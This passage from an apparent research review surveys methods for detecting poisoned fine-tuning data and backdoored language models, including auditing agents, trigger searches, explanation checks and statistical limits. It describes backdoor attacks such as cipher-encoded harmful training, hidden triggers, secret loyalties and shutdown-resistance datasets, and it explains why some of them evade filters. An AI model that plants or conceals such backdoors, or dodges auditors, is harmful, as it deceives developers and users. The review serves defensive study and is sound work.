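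Querying the model alone gave an AUROC not far above chance, because an agent that cannot see the data has little basis for choosing its queries. Reading the data alone worked far better, with an AUROC of 0.849, but adding free-form queries lowered it to 0.788. Access to the model helped when the agent could also run a systematic test. Reading alone gave a TPR of 23.1% at 1% FPR, and adding queries and the standard benchmark raised it to 35.6%. With the tailored benchmark, which the agent could build around what it had read, the TPR was 47.7%.

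On this evidence, the set with data, queries and the tailored benchmark is a better choice than the full set of tools, which produced the paper's headline result of 56.2%. The smaller set has the highest AUROC and caught 45.3% of the attacks with no false alarms. Its TPR at 5% FPR was only 2.5 percentage points below the full set's.

### Why more tools did not always help

Reading alone has a higher AUROC than the full set of tools (0.849 against 0.811) but less than half the TPR at 1% FPR. This is possible because AUROC compares every attack's score with every benign job's score, including those in the middle of the scale, while TPR at 1% FPR depends only on how many attacks score higher than nearly all the benign jobs.

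Additional tools mostly moved attacks to the top of the scale. An agent that has only read a strange dataset may give a cautious score, but once it has seen the model answer harmful requests, it can justify a 9. The tools also raised the scores of some benign jobs, because a persistent agent can find real weaknesses in a harmlessly fine-tuned model. This made middle scores harder to interpret. In the published excerpts, the benign jobs with protein sequences and teaching code both scored 6, the same as the attack with number sequences.

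A few benign audits can strongly affect the TPR at 1% FPR. In the final two rows of the table, adding Python appears to raise it from 4.2% to 56.2%, the largest gain from any tool, but the AUROC is the same in both rows and the TPR at 5% FPR barely changes. Without Python, one or more benign audits probably happened to get the highest possible score, so no cut-off could exclude them and still catch the attacks. Python is useful for ciphers, but these figures don't show that it adds 52 percentage points to the TPR.

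Other agents have trouble with additional tools too. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 13 tool configurations for investigating 56 models with hidden behaviours, but no access to the training data. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its runs. A tool that adjusted the suspect model's internal activations to make it more honest lowered this to 22.3%. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised it to 58.0%.

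Sheshadri and colleagues call the underlying problem a tool-to-agent gap. A tool may produce the right evidence, but the agent may underuse it, fail to separate it from noise, or fail to work out what it implies. This gap could also explain why free-form queries added so little to data reading in the study by Egler and colleagues. The tailored benchmark's result is easier to interpret because it includes an overall rate of harmful answers as well as the answers themselves.

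### Which attacks the agent found

With all the tools and a cut-off of 9, the agent caught every attack in at least one of its 20 audits, but it caught some much more often than others. The insecure code with a marker received some of the highest average scores. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data probably included text about "sleeper agents", models with backdoors of this kind. If so, the agent succeeded partly because it recognized a well-known attack, and a trigger unlike any in the literature might be harder to find.

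The agent also did well on the obedient persona and the fixed instruction. Both attacks have triggers that are visible in the data, so the agent could copy them into its own tests. Newer models may not need those tests. In experiments for *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), recent language-model auditors reliably flagged both attacks by reading the data.

The ciphers are the best argument for giving the agent access to the model. The harmful part of the training data is encoded, so the rows don't look harmful to a content filter. The agent learned the substitution cipher from a few examples, wrote an encoded request and sent it to the original and fine-tuned models. The original model could not decode it, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer. This difference is much stronger evidence than encoded text in the dataset, which could be innocent. The verse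 cipher was harder to detect because the agent had to track word positions over a long passage instead of replacing letters.

The agent caught the number sequences least often. A misaligned model generated them, and another model trained on them can pick up the first model's tendencies even though the numbers appear meaningless. The rows contain no objectionable text and no trigger to test. When the agent did give this job a high score, it had often mistaken the instruction to reply only with numbers for a jailbreak, then used that instruction to obtain harmful answers. In the published audit, the fine-tuned model gave slightly fewer harmful answers on the benchmark than the original (4.33% against 5.33%). The agent still gave the job a 6, so even a correct detection of this attack may rest on doubtful reasoning.

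### Finding ten poisoned rows in a thousand

An agent that reads one row at a time can easily miss rare poison. The test dataset with 1% poison consisted of 990 ordinary HelpSteer rows and ten examples of the obedient persona. If the agent reads 20 random rows, it has about an 18% chance of seeing any of the ten. If it sees none, it has no reason to test the model with that persona.

The summariser removes this luck by having a cheaper model read everything. It splits 1,000 rows into ten blocks and copies suspicious rows word for word, so the agent can reuse them in its tests. Egler and colleagues found that this tool let the agent detect an attack it otherwise usually missed. The ordinary HelpSteer data, one of the five benign jobs, is an approximate control. In the published reports, the agent gave it a score of 3 and gave the version with ten poisoned rows a 9.

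This success depended on the poisoned rows being recognisable. Each one openly told the model to take on an obedient persona, and the summariser was looking for such rows. Reading every row would not help as much if the ten poisoned rows looked like the others.

This one attack also can't explain the summariser's full effect on the overall results. Adding the summariser to data and queries raised the TPR at 0% FPR from 5.6% to 41.9%, a gain of 36 percentage points. One attack makes up only 20 of the 160 audits, so it can add at most 12.5 points. At 5% FPR the gain was about 11 points, which one attack could almost explain. Much of the gain at 0% FPR therefore probably came from the benign jobs. A summary that lists nothing suspicious in the whole dataset may have kept the agent from giving a harmless job a very high score.

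### Ten audits instead of one

Two audits of the same job can produce different scores, because the agent chooses which rows to read and can become fixated on a few of them. Egler and colleagues therefore tested what they call a super-agent. Ten agents first audit the job independently. Another agent then receives their conclusions, can read their full transcripts, and investigates the job itself before giving the final score. It is prompted to gather more evidence if the ten disagree.

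All the agents in this test had just the data viewer and model queries.

| Method | TPR at 0% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Ten audits and a final one | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

The improvement is about 44 percentage points at 0% FPR but only 15 at 5%. This suggests that the main benefit came from correcting occasional extreme scores for benign jobs. A single agent that gives a benign job an extreme score can ruin the result at 0% FPR, but it has less influence when the final agent can see that nine others found nothing. The smaller gain at 5% FPR probably comes from attacks that one agent missed and another found.

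Repeating a simple audit was also much more reliable than giving one agent every tool. The super-agent caught 49.4% of the attacks at 0% FPR, compared with 6.2% for a single agent with all the tools. The ten initial audits cost about $1 each and would add roughly 8% to the cost of an average fine-tuning job, excluding the final agent. Instead of running the final agent, a company could take the median of the ten scores, which would be cheaper and might bring much of the same benefit.

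### How much weight the figures can bear

With 100 benign audits, an FPR of 1% means one false alarm, and the published TPR at 0% FPR depends heavily on that one audit. With all the tools, a cut-off of 9 gives a 1% FPR and catches 56.2% of the attack audits (90 of 160). At 0% FPR, the TPR is 6.2%, or ten audits. If the scores are whole numbers, as they are in all the published reports, then ten attack audits scored 10, while 80 attack audits and one benign audit scored 9. If that benign audit had scored 8, the TPR at 0% FPR would have been 56.2%.

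Some of the figures at 1% FPR don't correspond to a cut-off a company could use, because a scale from 0 to 10 allows very few cut-offs and often none of them gives an FPR of exactly 1%. The three figures for model queries alone (0%, 1.4% and 6.9%) lie on a straight line, so the middle one appears to be an interpolation.

The 100 benign audits cover only five datasets, so they are not independent. Even if they were, one false alarm would be compatible with a true false positive rate (FPR) anywhere from about 0.2% to 5.4%. Auditing the same dataset 20 times shows how consistently the agent scores that dataset, but little about how it would score a different one. If a sixth benign dataset had scored 9 or more in all 20 of its audits, the FPR would have risen from 1% to 17.5%. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 9 using the same audits they used to measure performance, so a company using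 it on new jobs should expect a different FPR.

The 160 attack audits cover eight attacks but only about four basic ideas. The dataset with 1% poison reuses the ten examples of the obedient persona. The two ciphers share a training method, and the two insecure-code datasets differ mainly in the marker. The number sequences came from a model that the researchers had trained on the insecure code.

Egler and colleagues class only one of the eight attacks, the insecure code with a marker, as a backdoor attack. But the persona, the fixed instruction and the ciphers also work as triggers, so six of the eight plant a backdoor in the broader sense and are relevant here. All six use a distinctive piece of text or an unusual encoding as the trigger. None uses an ordinary topic or sentence structure, so the study can't show whether the agent would find a trigger of that kind.

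The published reports also look better than the average audit. If the eight attack scores and five benign scores (2, 3, 4, 6 and 6) in those excerpts were typical, the AUROC would be 0.975, but the researchers measured 0.811 with all the tools. The excerpts illustrate how the agent can succeed, but they are a poor guide to its success rate.

### What newer models can read from the data

Claude Sonnet 4 is far less capable than the models of late 2026. The choice of model affected the results in the original study, where OpenAI's o3 had a slightly lower TPR than Claude with the same two tools. Nobody appears to have repeated these audits with a newer model, but several studies from 2026 test parts of the same task.

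The most informative study of data reading is *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026). It collects 6,575 small datasets that resemble ordinary training data but cause at least one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as though it were the nineteenth century. An auditor reads a dataset and picks which of the eight behaviours it expects the dataset to cause. Most of the datasets cause more than one behaviour, so a random guess would be right half the time on the 64 datasets in the main comparison.

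GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right in 86% of trials, and machine-learning researchers were right in 63%. But 67% of these datasets made the trained model more likely to resist shutdown, so an auditor could have beaten the researchers by always giving that answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol often defaulted to it. A fairer measure is how often an auditor picked the behaviour that the dataset was meant to cause. Guessing would score 12.5% on this measure. The researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, so it clearly extracted something from the data that most experts could not.

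These datasets were deliberately hard, and the auditors missed many of them. Three versions of GPT-5.6 all failed to pick the intended behaviour for 20% of the full collection, even though they knew that every dataset caused one of eight listed behaviours, which a developer wouldn't know. The test included no clean datasets, so it couldn't measure a false positive rate to compare with the 1% in the earlier study.

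In the same test, an auditor with the list of eight possible behaviours and the trained model wouldn't have to predict anything, because it could test the model for each one. A real developer has no such list, and there are far too many possible behaviours to test them all. A prediction from the data is therefore useful even when it is often wrong, if the auditor can then check it on the model. If GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its best guesses and an agent tested each one on the model, the result could be considerably better than 57%, but Ye and colleagues tested only predictions made from reading the data.

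### When the data or the model gives nothing away

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect cipher attacks without the training data. They planted known behaviours in several hundred models and trained a small add-on that makes such a model describe what it has learned. They then attached it to nine models that had learned to answer encoded harmful requests. Another program condensed the models' answers into five guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was correct in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models had at least one such run.

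This is close to the 56.2% for Claude with all its tools, but the two figures measure different things. The 57.8% allows five guesses per run and covers only attacked models, so it doesn't account for false alarms. The add-on also needed extensive training, so it is not a zero-shot auditor. Its descriptions said that the model would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned the cipher. An agent that has read the data can tell the developer which encoding triggers the behaviour and which rows caused it.

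Other attacks can be easier to detect from the data than from the trained model, or the reverse. Data filters did very badly against the attack by Draganov and colleagues, but audits of the trained model sometimes detected it, though less successfully when the model had a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger found the reverse with their secretly loyal models. Claude Haiku 4.5 could pick out some of the poisoned conversations by reading them, while audits of the trained model alone failed almost completely unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured.

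That politician appears in the poisoned conversations, so an agent with access to both the data and the model could find the name and then question the model about it. Neither study tested such an agent. Knowing the name would not guarantee success, since auditors who had it still seldom exposed the model's loyalty. The agent would probably also have to learn from the data what kind of user triggers the behaviour, and then imitate one convincingly over a whole conversation.

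## Can an auditor recognise a poisoned model from its behaviour alone?

A developer who downloads a finished model seldom gets its training data. The auditor then has to look for a backdoor without having seen the trigger, in a model that behaves normally until the trigger appears. Guessing the trigger without some clue is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different triggers of just three tokens.

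### Interviewing the model

The most direct way to use a language model as the auditor is to have it interview the suspect model. In Petri, an open-source tool that automates this, an auditor model questions the target model, and a judge model then grades the transcript for the behaviour of interest (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026).

Each audit starts from a seed instruction that tells the auditor what type of audit to run. The auditor invents a suitable scenario and plays it out over many turns. If a line of questioning is unproductive, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) counts 181 ready-made seed instructions in Petri 2.0. In their work on models with hidden behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues ran an earlier set of 106 seeds three times on each model, with up to 15 turns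 per conversation. This produced about 318 transcripts per model, which Claude Sonnet 4 scored for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

Petri audits models using only language models that need no training for the task, so it is the closest model-auditing equivalent to the judges that read training data. It has performed poorly on poisoned models. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, its scores barely separated poisoned models from a clean one. Lamerton and Roger also included Petri in their audits, which were mostly unsuccessful, although detection rose somewhat when auditors were told whom the hidden behaviour favoured.

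Three hundred conversations can cover many kinds of misbehaviour, but they reveal a backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger. The other methods in this section therefore use different sources of information.

### Asking the model for its own trigger

The suspect model has learned to respond to the trigger, so it might be able to name it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested this on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their prompt explained what a backdoor is, gave the model a request of the kind the backdoor affects, and asked it to propose a trigger. They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger:

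score = (tokens in both the guess and the trigger) / (tokens in either).

If the trigger has three tokens and the guess consists of two of them, the score is 2/3. For each request, the researchers counted only the best of several guesses.

The poisoned models scored 0. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", a known weakness of language models. A model that learns that a trigger leads to a behaviour often can't name the trigger when given the behaviour. They then retrained the models on the same data with requests and responses swapped, but the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per request. Earlier researchers had more success with this approach on larger models, including GPT-4o, but their backdoors were simpler.

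A further round of reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposed a trigger, and a program attached it to ten requests. The model's reward depended on how often the bad behaviour followed, with a bonus for short triggers. After this training, the scores for five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 with five guesses per request. The lowest score understates the result, because the model had found a shorter version of the trigger that also worked.

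Shen and colleagues' method is a promising way to recover triggers, but it isn't a zero-shot audit. It looks more like trial and error than introspection, since the reward comes from testing each guess. The auditor also has to know which bad behaviour to test for, and the swapped examples come from the poisoned training data. A developer who has only the model would have to skip the step that uses those examples, and the main results don't show how well the method would work without it.

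### Checking each answer during use

If an auditor can wait for the attacker to use the trigger, it doesn't have to find the trigger itself. It then has to notice when an individual answer looks wrong. This can't show that a model is clean before release, but it could stop the backdoor from doing harm.

*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) treats a backdoor as a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's answer. Good reasoning wouldn't support an answer reached this way, so the paper's two-step method makes the model reason, which should expose a contradiction.

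First, the suspect model answers the question again, this time following a worked example that shows how to interpret a question, assess every option and draw a conclusion. A language model, GPT-4 in the experiments, then compares the reasoning with the original answer. It flags the original answer if the new answer is different, or if the reasoning mentions a trigger or special rule or contradicts the original answer.

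In one published example, a question asks what an observer can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The trigger "cf" precedes the question, and the backdoor makes the model choose option C, the object's size. In the model's reasoning, comparing the two brightnesses can help to estimate the object's distance, which is option D, and size is not the only factor in brightness, but the model still chooses C.

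The table compares Chain-of-Scrutiny with simply asking the model to explain its decision. Its TPR is measured on triggered questions, and its FPR on ordinary questions put to a clean model.

| Questions | GPT-4, asked to explain, TPR / FPR | GPT-4, Chain-of-Scrutiny, TPR / FPR | Gemini, Chain-of-Scrutiny, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 6% / 11% | 86% / 19% | 87.25% / 25.64% |
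| Common sense (CSQA) | 8% / 19% | 92% / 16% | 71.50% / 24.26% |
| School science (ARC) | 10% / 2% | 95% / 3% | 87.25% / 5.56% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 15% / 60% | 91% / 57% | 81.25% / 77.33% |

The worked example makes a large difference, but the false positive rates are too high for most uses. On algebra questions, Gemini's results correspond to an AUROC of about 0.52, which is close to chance. Reasoning often changes a model's answer to a hard question, and the method treats any change as a warning sign. Li and colleagues suggest checking only whether the reasoning supports the final answer, which would lower both rates.

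A more serious problem for anyone worried about poisoned data is that Li and colleagues planted all their backdoors through the prompt. They added hidden instructions to the user's question or the system prompt, and changed no training data or weights. They expect the method to work on poisoned training data in principle, but warn that the smaller open models an attacker could poison may not reason well enough for it.

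### Does the explanation match the text?

Later results support that warning. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on poisoned data to classify texts by sentiment, topic, toxicity or question type. They then adapted Chain-of-Scrutiny to check them. Across 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger, the adapted method's AUROC ranged from 0.25 to 0.92. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of clean texts, it missed more than 90% of attacks in 35 of the 40.

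The second figure makes Chain-of-Scrutiny look worse than it is, because the method produced so many tied scores that the threshold often flagged no clean texts, although 5% was allowed. The AUROC is fairer because it needs no threshold, but even by that measure the method was unreliable. The comparison can't show whether small models, trained backdoors or the change of task caused the drop.

Liu and Zou's own method, Groundedness Drift, replaces the judge with a count of shared words. The suspect model gives a label and a short reason for it. The drift score is

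D = 1 − max(G₁, G₂),

where G₁ is the share of meaningful words in the reason that also occur in the text, and G₂ is the reason's greatest similarity to any one clause of the text, with more weight on rarer words. Suppose a film review says that the plot drags and the acting is wooden. A clean model might label it negative because "the plot drags and the acting is wooden". Every meaningful word comes from the review, so the drift is 0. If a trigger makes the model label it positive, the model might cite "a moving, delightful story". None of those words is in the review, so the drift is close to 1.

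The auditor scores 256 clean texts and sets a separate threshold for each label so that about 5% of the clean texts with that label exceed it. The AUROC was at least 0.94 in 39 of the 40 combinations. The exception was one type of trigger in news articles, where the AUROC was 0.749 for one model but 0.996 for the other. The method never flagged more than 3.7% of the clean test texts.

A simple statistical test therefore did much better than a language model at judging the same kind of evidence. The language model judge looked for contradictions between the reason and the label, but a backdoored model can give a reason that fits a wrong label. For example, "A moving, delightful story" is consistent with "positive". The problem only appears when the auditor compares the reason with the text. A language model could make that comparison too, but Liu and Zou didn't test a judge with those instructions.

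The test depends on the model giving a careless reason. When the poisoning also affected the explanations, the AUROC on news articles fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. A more thorough version prompts the model to quote its evidence, then has it classify the quotes alone, the text without them, and separate parts of the text. This raised the AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.67. At a false positive rate of 10%, this version still missed about half of the attacks, so Liu and Zou recommend it only for choosing which answers a person should review.

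### Comparing the model with its base

Fine-tuned models usually start from a public base model. If the base is clean, the auditor can look for behaviour that fine-tuning added. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this approach to find poisoning that affects a whole task. In one of the paper's models, requests for a short verse produce verses that mention Guatemala. In the terms used here, the task itself is the trigger, although the paper describes this as poisoning without a trigger because no special phrase activates it.

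The method begins with a list of 141 tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes a continuation of every prompt, and both models then read the same text. At each position, the auditor compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token, p and q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. JS is 0 when the two models make identical predictions and highest when their predictions don't overlap. The method averages JS over all the positions and prompts for each task, then keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

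Benign fine-tuning also changes a model, so a high average doesn't prove poisoning. The auditor therefore collects 90 responses from each model for each of the three tasks and looks for phrases of one to six words that the fine-tuned model repeats and the base model never uses. The method classifies the fine-tuned model as poisoned if any such phrase appears in at least 60% of its responses. For example, "Guatemala" appeared in 87% of the verses.

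Sun and colleagues tested this on 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama and half on Qwen. Each model was trained on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| Result | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Models with an ASR of at least 60% | 53 | 49 |
| Affected task among the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Poisoning detected when the auditor is given the task | 64 | 68 |
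| Correct task reported by the full method | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The method found the right task in just over half of the models, but many of the models it missed had barely learned the behaviour. Among the 53 Llama models with a high attack success rate, it found the right task in 45, or 85%. It also caught some weaker attacks through side effects. One model mentioned the planted content in only 52% of its responses but used the word "shiny" in 74%, because three of the ten poisoned training examples happened to contain that word.

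In a larger test, the method flagged one of 30 clean models. With so few models, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. The method needs the comparison with the base model to keep this rate low. Without it, the phrase search detected 107 of the 108 Llama models when given the affected task, but it also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones on at least one task. When Sun and colleagues searched all 141 tasks instead of the shortlist of three, they flagged 21 clean models and named the right task for only 16 poisoned ones.

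The researchers' main experiment used ordinary training data from only 20 tasks, and the method identified the poisoned task in eight of 12 models. With 40 or 100 tasks, changes caused by the ordinary data pushed the poisoned task out of the top three, and the method identified it in at most two models. Shortlisting ten tasks instead of three raised the number back to eight, but took 3.3 times as much response generation. A developer auditing a general-purpose assistant will therefore probably need a longer shortlist. The poisoned task must also be on the original list. When the researchers removed it, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

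### Where a language model could help

Localize-and-Detect is entirely statistical. It counts phrases without using their meaning, so it flagged the clean model when "make sure" kept appearing in the model's summaries of dialogues. A person would dismiss this evidence at a glance, and a language model probably would too.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, which combines the two approaches for models that write code. The auditor chooses a type of security flaw and collects harmless coding prompts whose answers could contain it. CodeScan adds one candidate token at a time to the end of the prompts and has the suspect model continue them. It then converts the code into syntax trees, to remove differences such as variable names, and looks for structures that recur across prompts.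 If it finds any, a language model judges whether they contain the flaw.

The division of labour makes sense because code is naturally repetitive. An earlier scanner, BAIT, treats very consistent output as a sign of a backdoor, so it can wrongly flag a standard list of months as an attacker's text. It also misses malicious code whose details vary. Even when Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the first token of the planted code, it recovered the rest in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models.

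CodeScan was more than 97% accurate on 117 models, covering four attacks and three types of flaw. This is the best result here for a method that uses a language model to judge a whole model's behaviour, but the language model's task is narrow. By the time it is used, a statistical step has found the suspicious code and the auditor has specified which flaw to look for, so CodeScan can't detect a flaw that nobody specified. It could also mistake a clean model that often writes insecure code for a poisoned one, although a developer would want to know about that anyway.

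### Searching for the trigger

An auditor that knows what bad behaviour to look for can try possible triggers until one produces it. The *ToxScreen* benchmark (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make the models answer harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about a particular person. The auditor has the model's weights and knows the target behaviour, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

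The simplest method, used by Hughes and colleagues, was also the most successful. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The ranking is statistical, although for some behaviours a language model decides whether each response counts as bad.

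This test is much easier than a real search because the trigger is always on the list and the researchers insert it where the model was trained to respond to it. A real auditor would have to think of the trigger. The search also takes a lot of computation, at about 3.6 million responses per model.

Searching for a trigger may be somewhat easier in practice because similar phrases can also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to various descriptions of Joe Biden, and it also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 97%. An auditor who tried the names of a few prominent politicians could have found this backdoor without trying Biden's.

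Gradient-based search, which uses the model's weights to choose which tokens to change, never recovered a trigger. Instead, it found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safeguards even though nobody planted them. The simpler search had a similar problem with ordinary tokens. In one Llama model, half of the non-trigger tokens had success rates of 53% or more. In a Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer, so the real trigger's position at the top of the list was not evidence that it was the trigger.

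To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly an input connects the model's behaviour to its weights. Real triggers tended to weaken this connection, apparently because they bypass the mechanism behind refusals. When the researchers kept only the candidates that reduced it to 80% of normal or less, they removed most of the false leads and retained nearly all the real triggers. This method requires access to the model's internals as well as its answers.

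No method reliably found every backdoor. Hughes and colleagues suggest that auditors can look for indirect signs, such as a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak or has an odd score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Some backdoors shifted that score by up to 10 percentage points. But the researchers measured the shift against a clean copy of the model with the same ordinary training. ToxScreen's auditor has no such copy, so it is hard for it to tell whether a score is odd.

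### What internal signals add

Microsoft released a scanner in February 2026 that gets its list of possible triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft's researchers found that backdoored models are especially prone to leaking the poisoned examples. The scanner prompts the model with the special tokens that normally structure a chat and extracts phrases that stand out in the output. This can give an auditor a short list of phrases to test, when testing every possible phrase would be infeasible.

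The scanner then ranks the phrases using the model's internal signals. When a trigger is present, the model's attention (the mechanism that determines which parts of the input affect the next token) concentrates on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the output becomes unusually predictable. A phrase doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger often activates the backdoor too. The scanner needs no training, no description of the bad behaviour and no language model as auditor. It does need the model's weights, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service.

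Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it is effective, with few false positives. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Independent tests suggest that the type of trigger also matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted text was related to the backdoor, and that sample would not have activated it. This tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the complete tool, but it shows that a model may not leak a trigger that is a way of talking.

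Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner. It flagged two of four models that had an ordinary trigger phrase, and ranked the correct phrase first for both. It flagged none of 18 models with task-level poisoning, whose median score of 0.14 was slightly below the 0.17 for clean models. The scanner is designed to detect trigger phrases, and these models had none. Yet the text it extracted from each of the 18 contained fragments of the planted content, and for seven of them the content itself was among the scanner's top ten phrases.

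## Why do model auditors miss poison or raise false alarms?

An auditor can miss a poisoned sample because nothing in the sample distinguishes it from clean data, or because the auditor misreads the evidence. A better model helps only in the second case. Some false alarms are plain mistakes, while others come from untampered data that are odd or mildly harmful.

### Clean-label poison passes a label check

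A label check such as VDC cannot detect clean-label poison because the labels match the images, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. VDC should flag such images about as often as it flags clean ones, which was 2.75% of the time on CIFAR-10. At that rate, it would remove about 14 of 500 poisoned airplanes labelled "airplane", and only because the model failed to recognise an airplane. A stronger vision-language model would make this mistake less often and so remove fewer poisoned images.

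Auditors also miss poisoned text when the response is a good answer. The LLM judge that Furukawa and Oprea tested caught 4.1% of the poisoned samples, and its low precision implies that it also flagged about 4.8% of the clean ones.

Checking whether the label fits the sample misses clean-label poison because its labels are correct, but other checks may still catch it. The picture may contain a visible trigger, and CGD caught clean-label attacks by measuring how quickly a classifier learned each sample. A developer who suspects clean-label poison should therefore try a different check before paying for a better model to run the same one.

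### What a single sample can reveal

Some poison leaves so little evidence that no question about a single sample would find it. A short piece of mathematics shows why.

Let P be the distribution of poisoned samples and Q the distribution of clean ones. Any rule that judges one sample at a time flags some set A of possible samples. Its TPR is P(A), the probability that a poisoned sample falls in A, and its FPR is Q(A). The total variation distance, TV, is the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) that any choice of A can produce. No rule can do better than that, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits TV in turn:

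TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2), where KL = Σₓ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, with natural logarithms. A language model may answer differently when given the same sample again, but this randomness doesn't help it, because a randomized rule is an average of deterministic rules.

Suppose that half of all clean responses have an even number of words, that 51% of poisoned responses do, and that the two kinds are otherwise identical. Then

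KL = 0.51 · log(0.51/0.50) + 0.49 · log(0.49/0.50) ≈ 0.0002,

and the limit is √0.0001 = 0.01. The best possible rule flags every response with an even number of words. It catches 51% of the poison and flags 50% of the clean data. Letting the auditor give graded scores hardly helps, since with a TV of 0.01 no scoring method can have an AUROC above 0.51.

This limit applies to any auditor, from a word count to the most capable language model, regardless of how much information it has. Even an attack-informed judge with a perfect description of both distributions would have to flag half of the clean responses to catch half of the poisoned ones.

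Measured results give only a lower bound on how strong the evidence in a sample is. On dirty-label images in CIFAR-10, VDC's TPR exceeded its FPR by about 97 percentage points, so TV must be at least about 0.97 there. A small gap may just mean that the auditor overlooked evidence. The judge that Chen and colleagues tested found more of the deliberately weak coding help once it had a report on the dataset, so the rows already contained some evidence that it had missed without the report.

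### What many samples can reveal

The limit loosens when the auditor judges many samples together. The probability of a batch of independent samples is the product of their separate probabilities, so the logarithms add up, and the KL divergence for n samples is n times the divergence for one. The limit becomes

TPR − FPR ≤ √(n · KL/2).

Here the auditor decides whether a whole source is poisoned, so TPR and FPR are shares of sources. The table continues the word-count example and compares the limit with what the best possible test would achieve.

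| Samples from one source | Limit on TPR − FPR | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2,500 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | none | 0.68 |
| 40,000 | none | 0.95 |

At 10,000 samples the formula gives 1, which doesn't rule out perfect detection but doesn't show that it is possible either. A clean source would have about 5,000 responses with an even number of words and a poisoned source about 5,100, and chance alone moves each count by about 50. A cut-off halfway between them, at 5,050, would catch 84% of poisoned sources and wrongly flag 16% of clean ones. With 40,000 samples, the halfway cut-off would catch 98% and wrongly flag 2%.

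This is a strong reason to test datasets as a whole, since evidence that is useless in one sample can become decisive across many. But the calculation assumes that every sample from a poisoned source is poisoned. If only 10% were, 50.1% of the samples would have an even number of words, the divergence would be about a hundred times smaller, and the auditor would need a million samples to do as well as it did with 10,000. At 1%, it would need 100 million. A developer who knows where the data came from should therefore test each supplier's data separately before mixing them. Even a correct verdict on a source would not identify its poisoned rows, because each row on its own would be just as uninformative.

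The mathematics also does not guarantee that a language model can carry out the test. The limit describes the best test possible with full knowledge of both distributions, whereas a zero-shot auditor has to guess which feature matters. If it checked 1,000 harmless features of a clean source with 10,000 samples, by chance about 23 would be at least two standard deviations more common than expected. In a poisoned source, the real clue would be hard to distinguish from these. The auditor also needs to know what is normal, which usually requires a clean dataset for comparison, and it has to cover enough of the data. Chen and colleagues' auditing agent typically sampled 100 to 200 rows, and at 200 rows the limit in the example is only 0.14.

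Language models do better when the pattern is in the meaning of the text. In the same study, the strongest bad tendency the models found in a dataset correlated at +0.79 with the number of failure types that emerged after training. An auditor can recognise a general slant from a modest sample of rows because each row contains a fair amount of evidence. An ordinary counting program is better at detecting faint differences in frequency, and an agent that can write code could use one if it could identify what to count.

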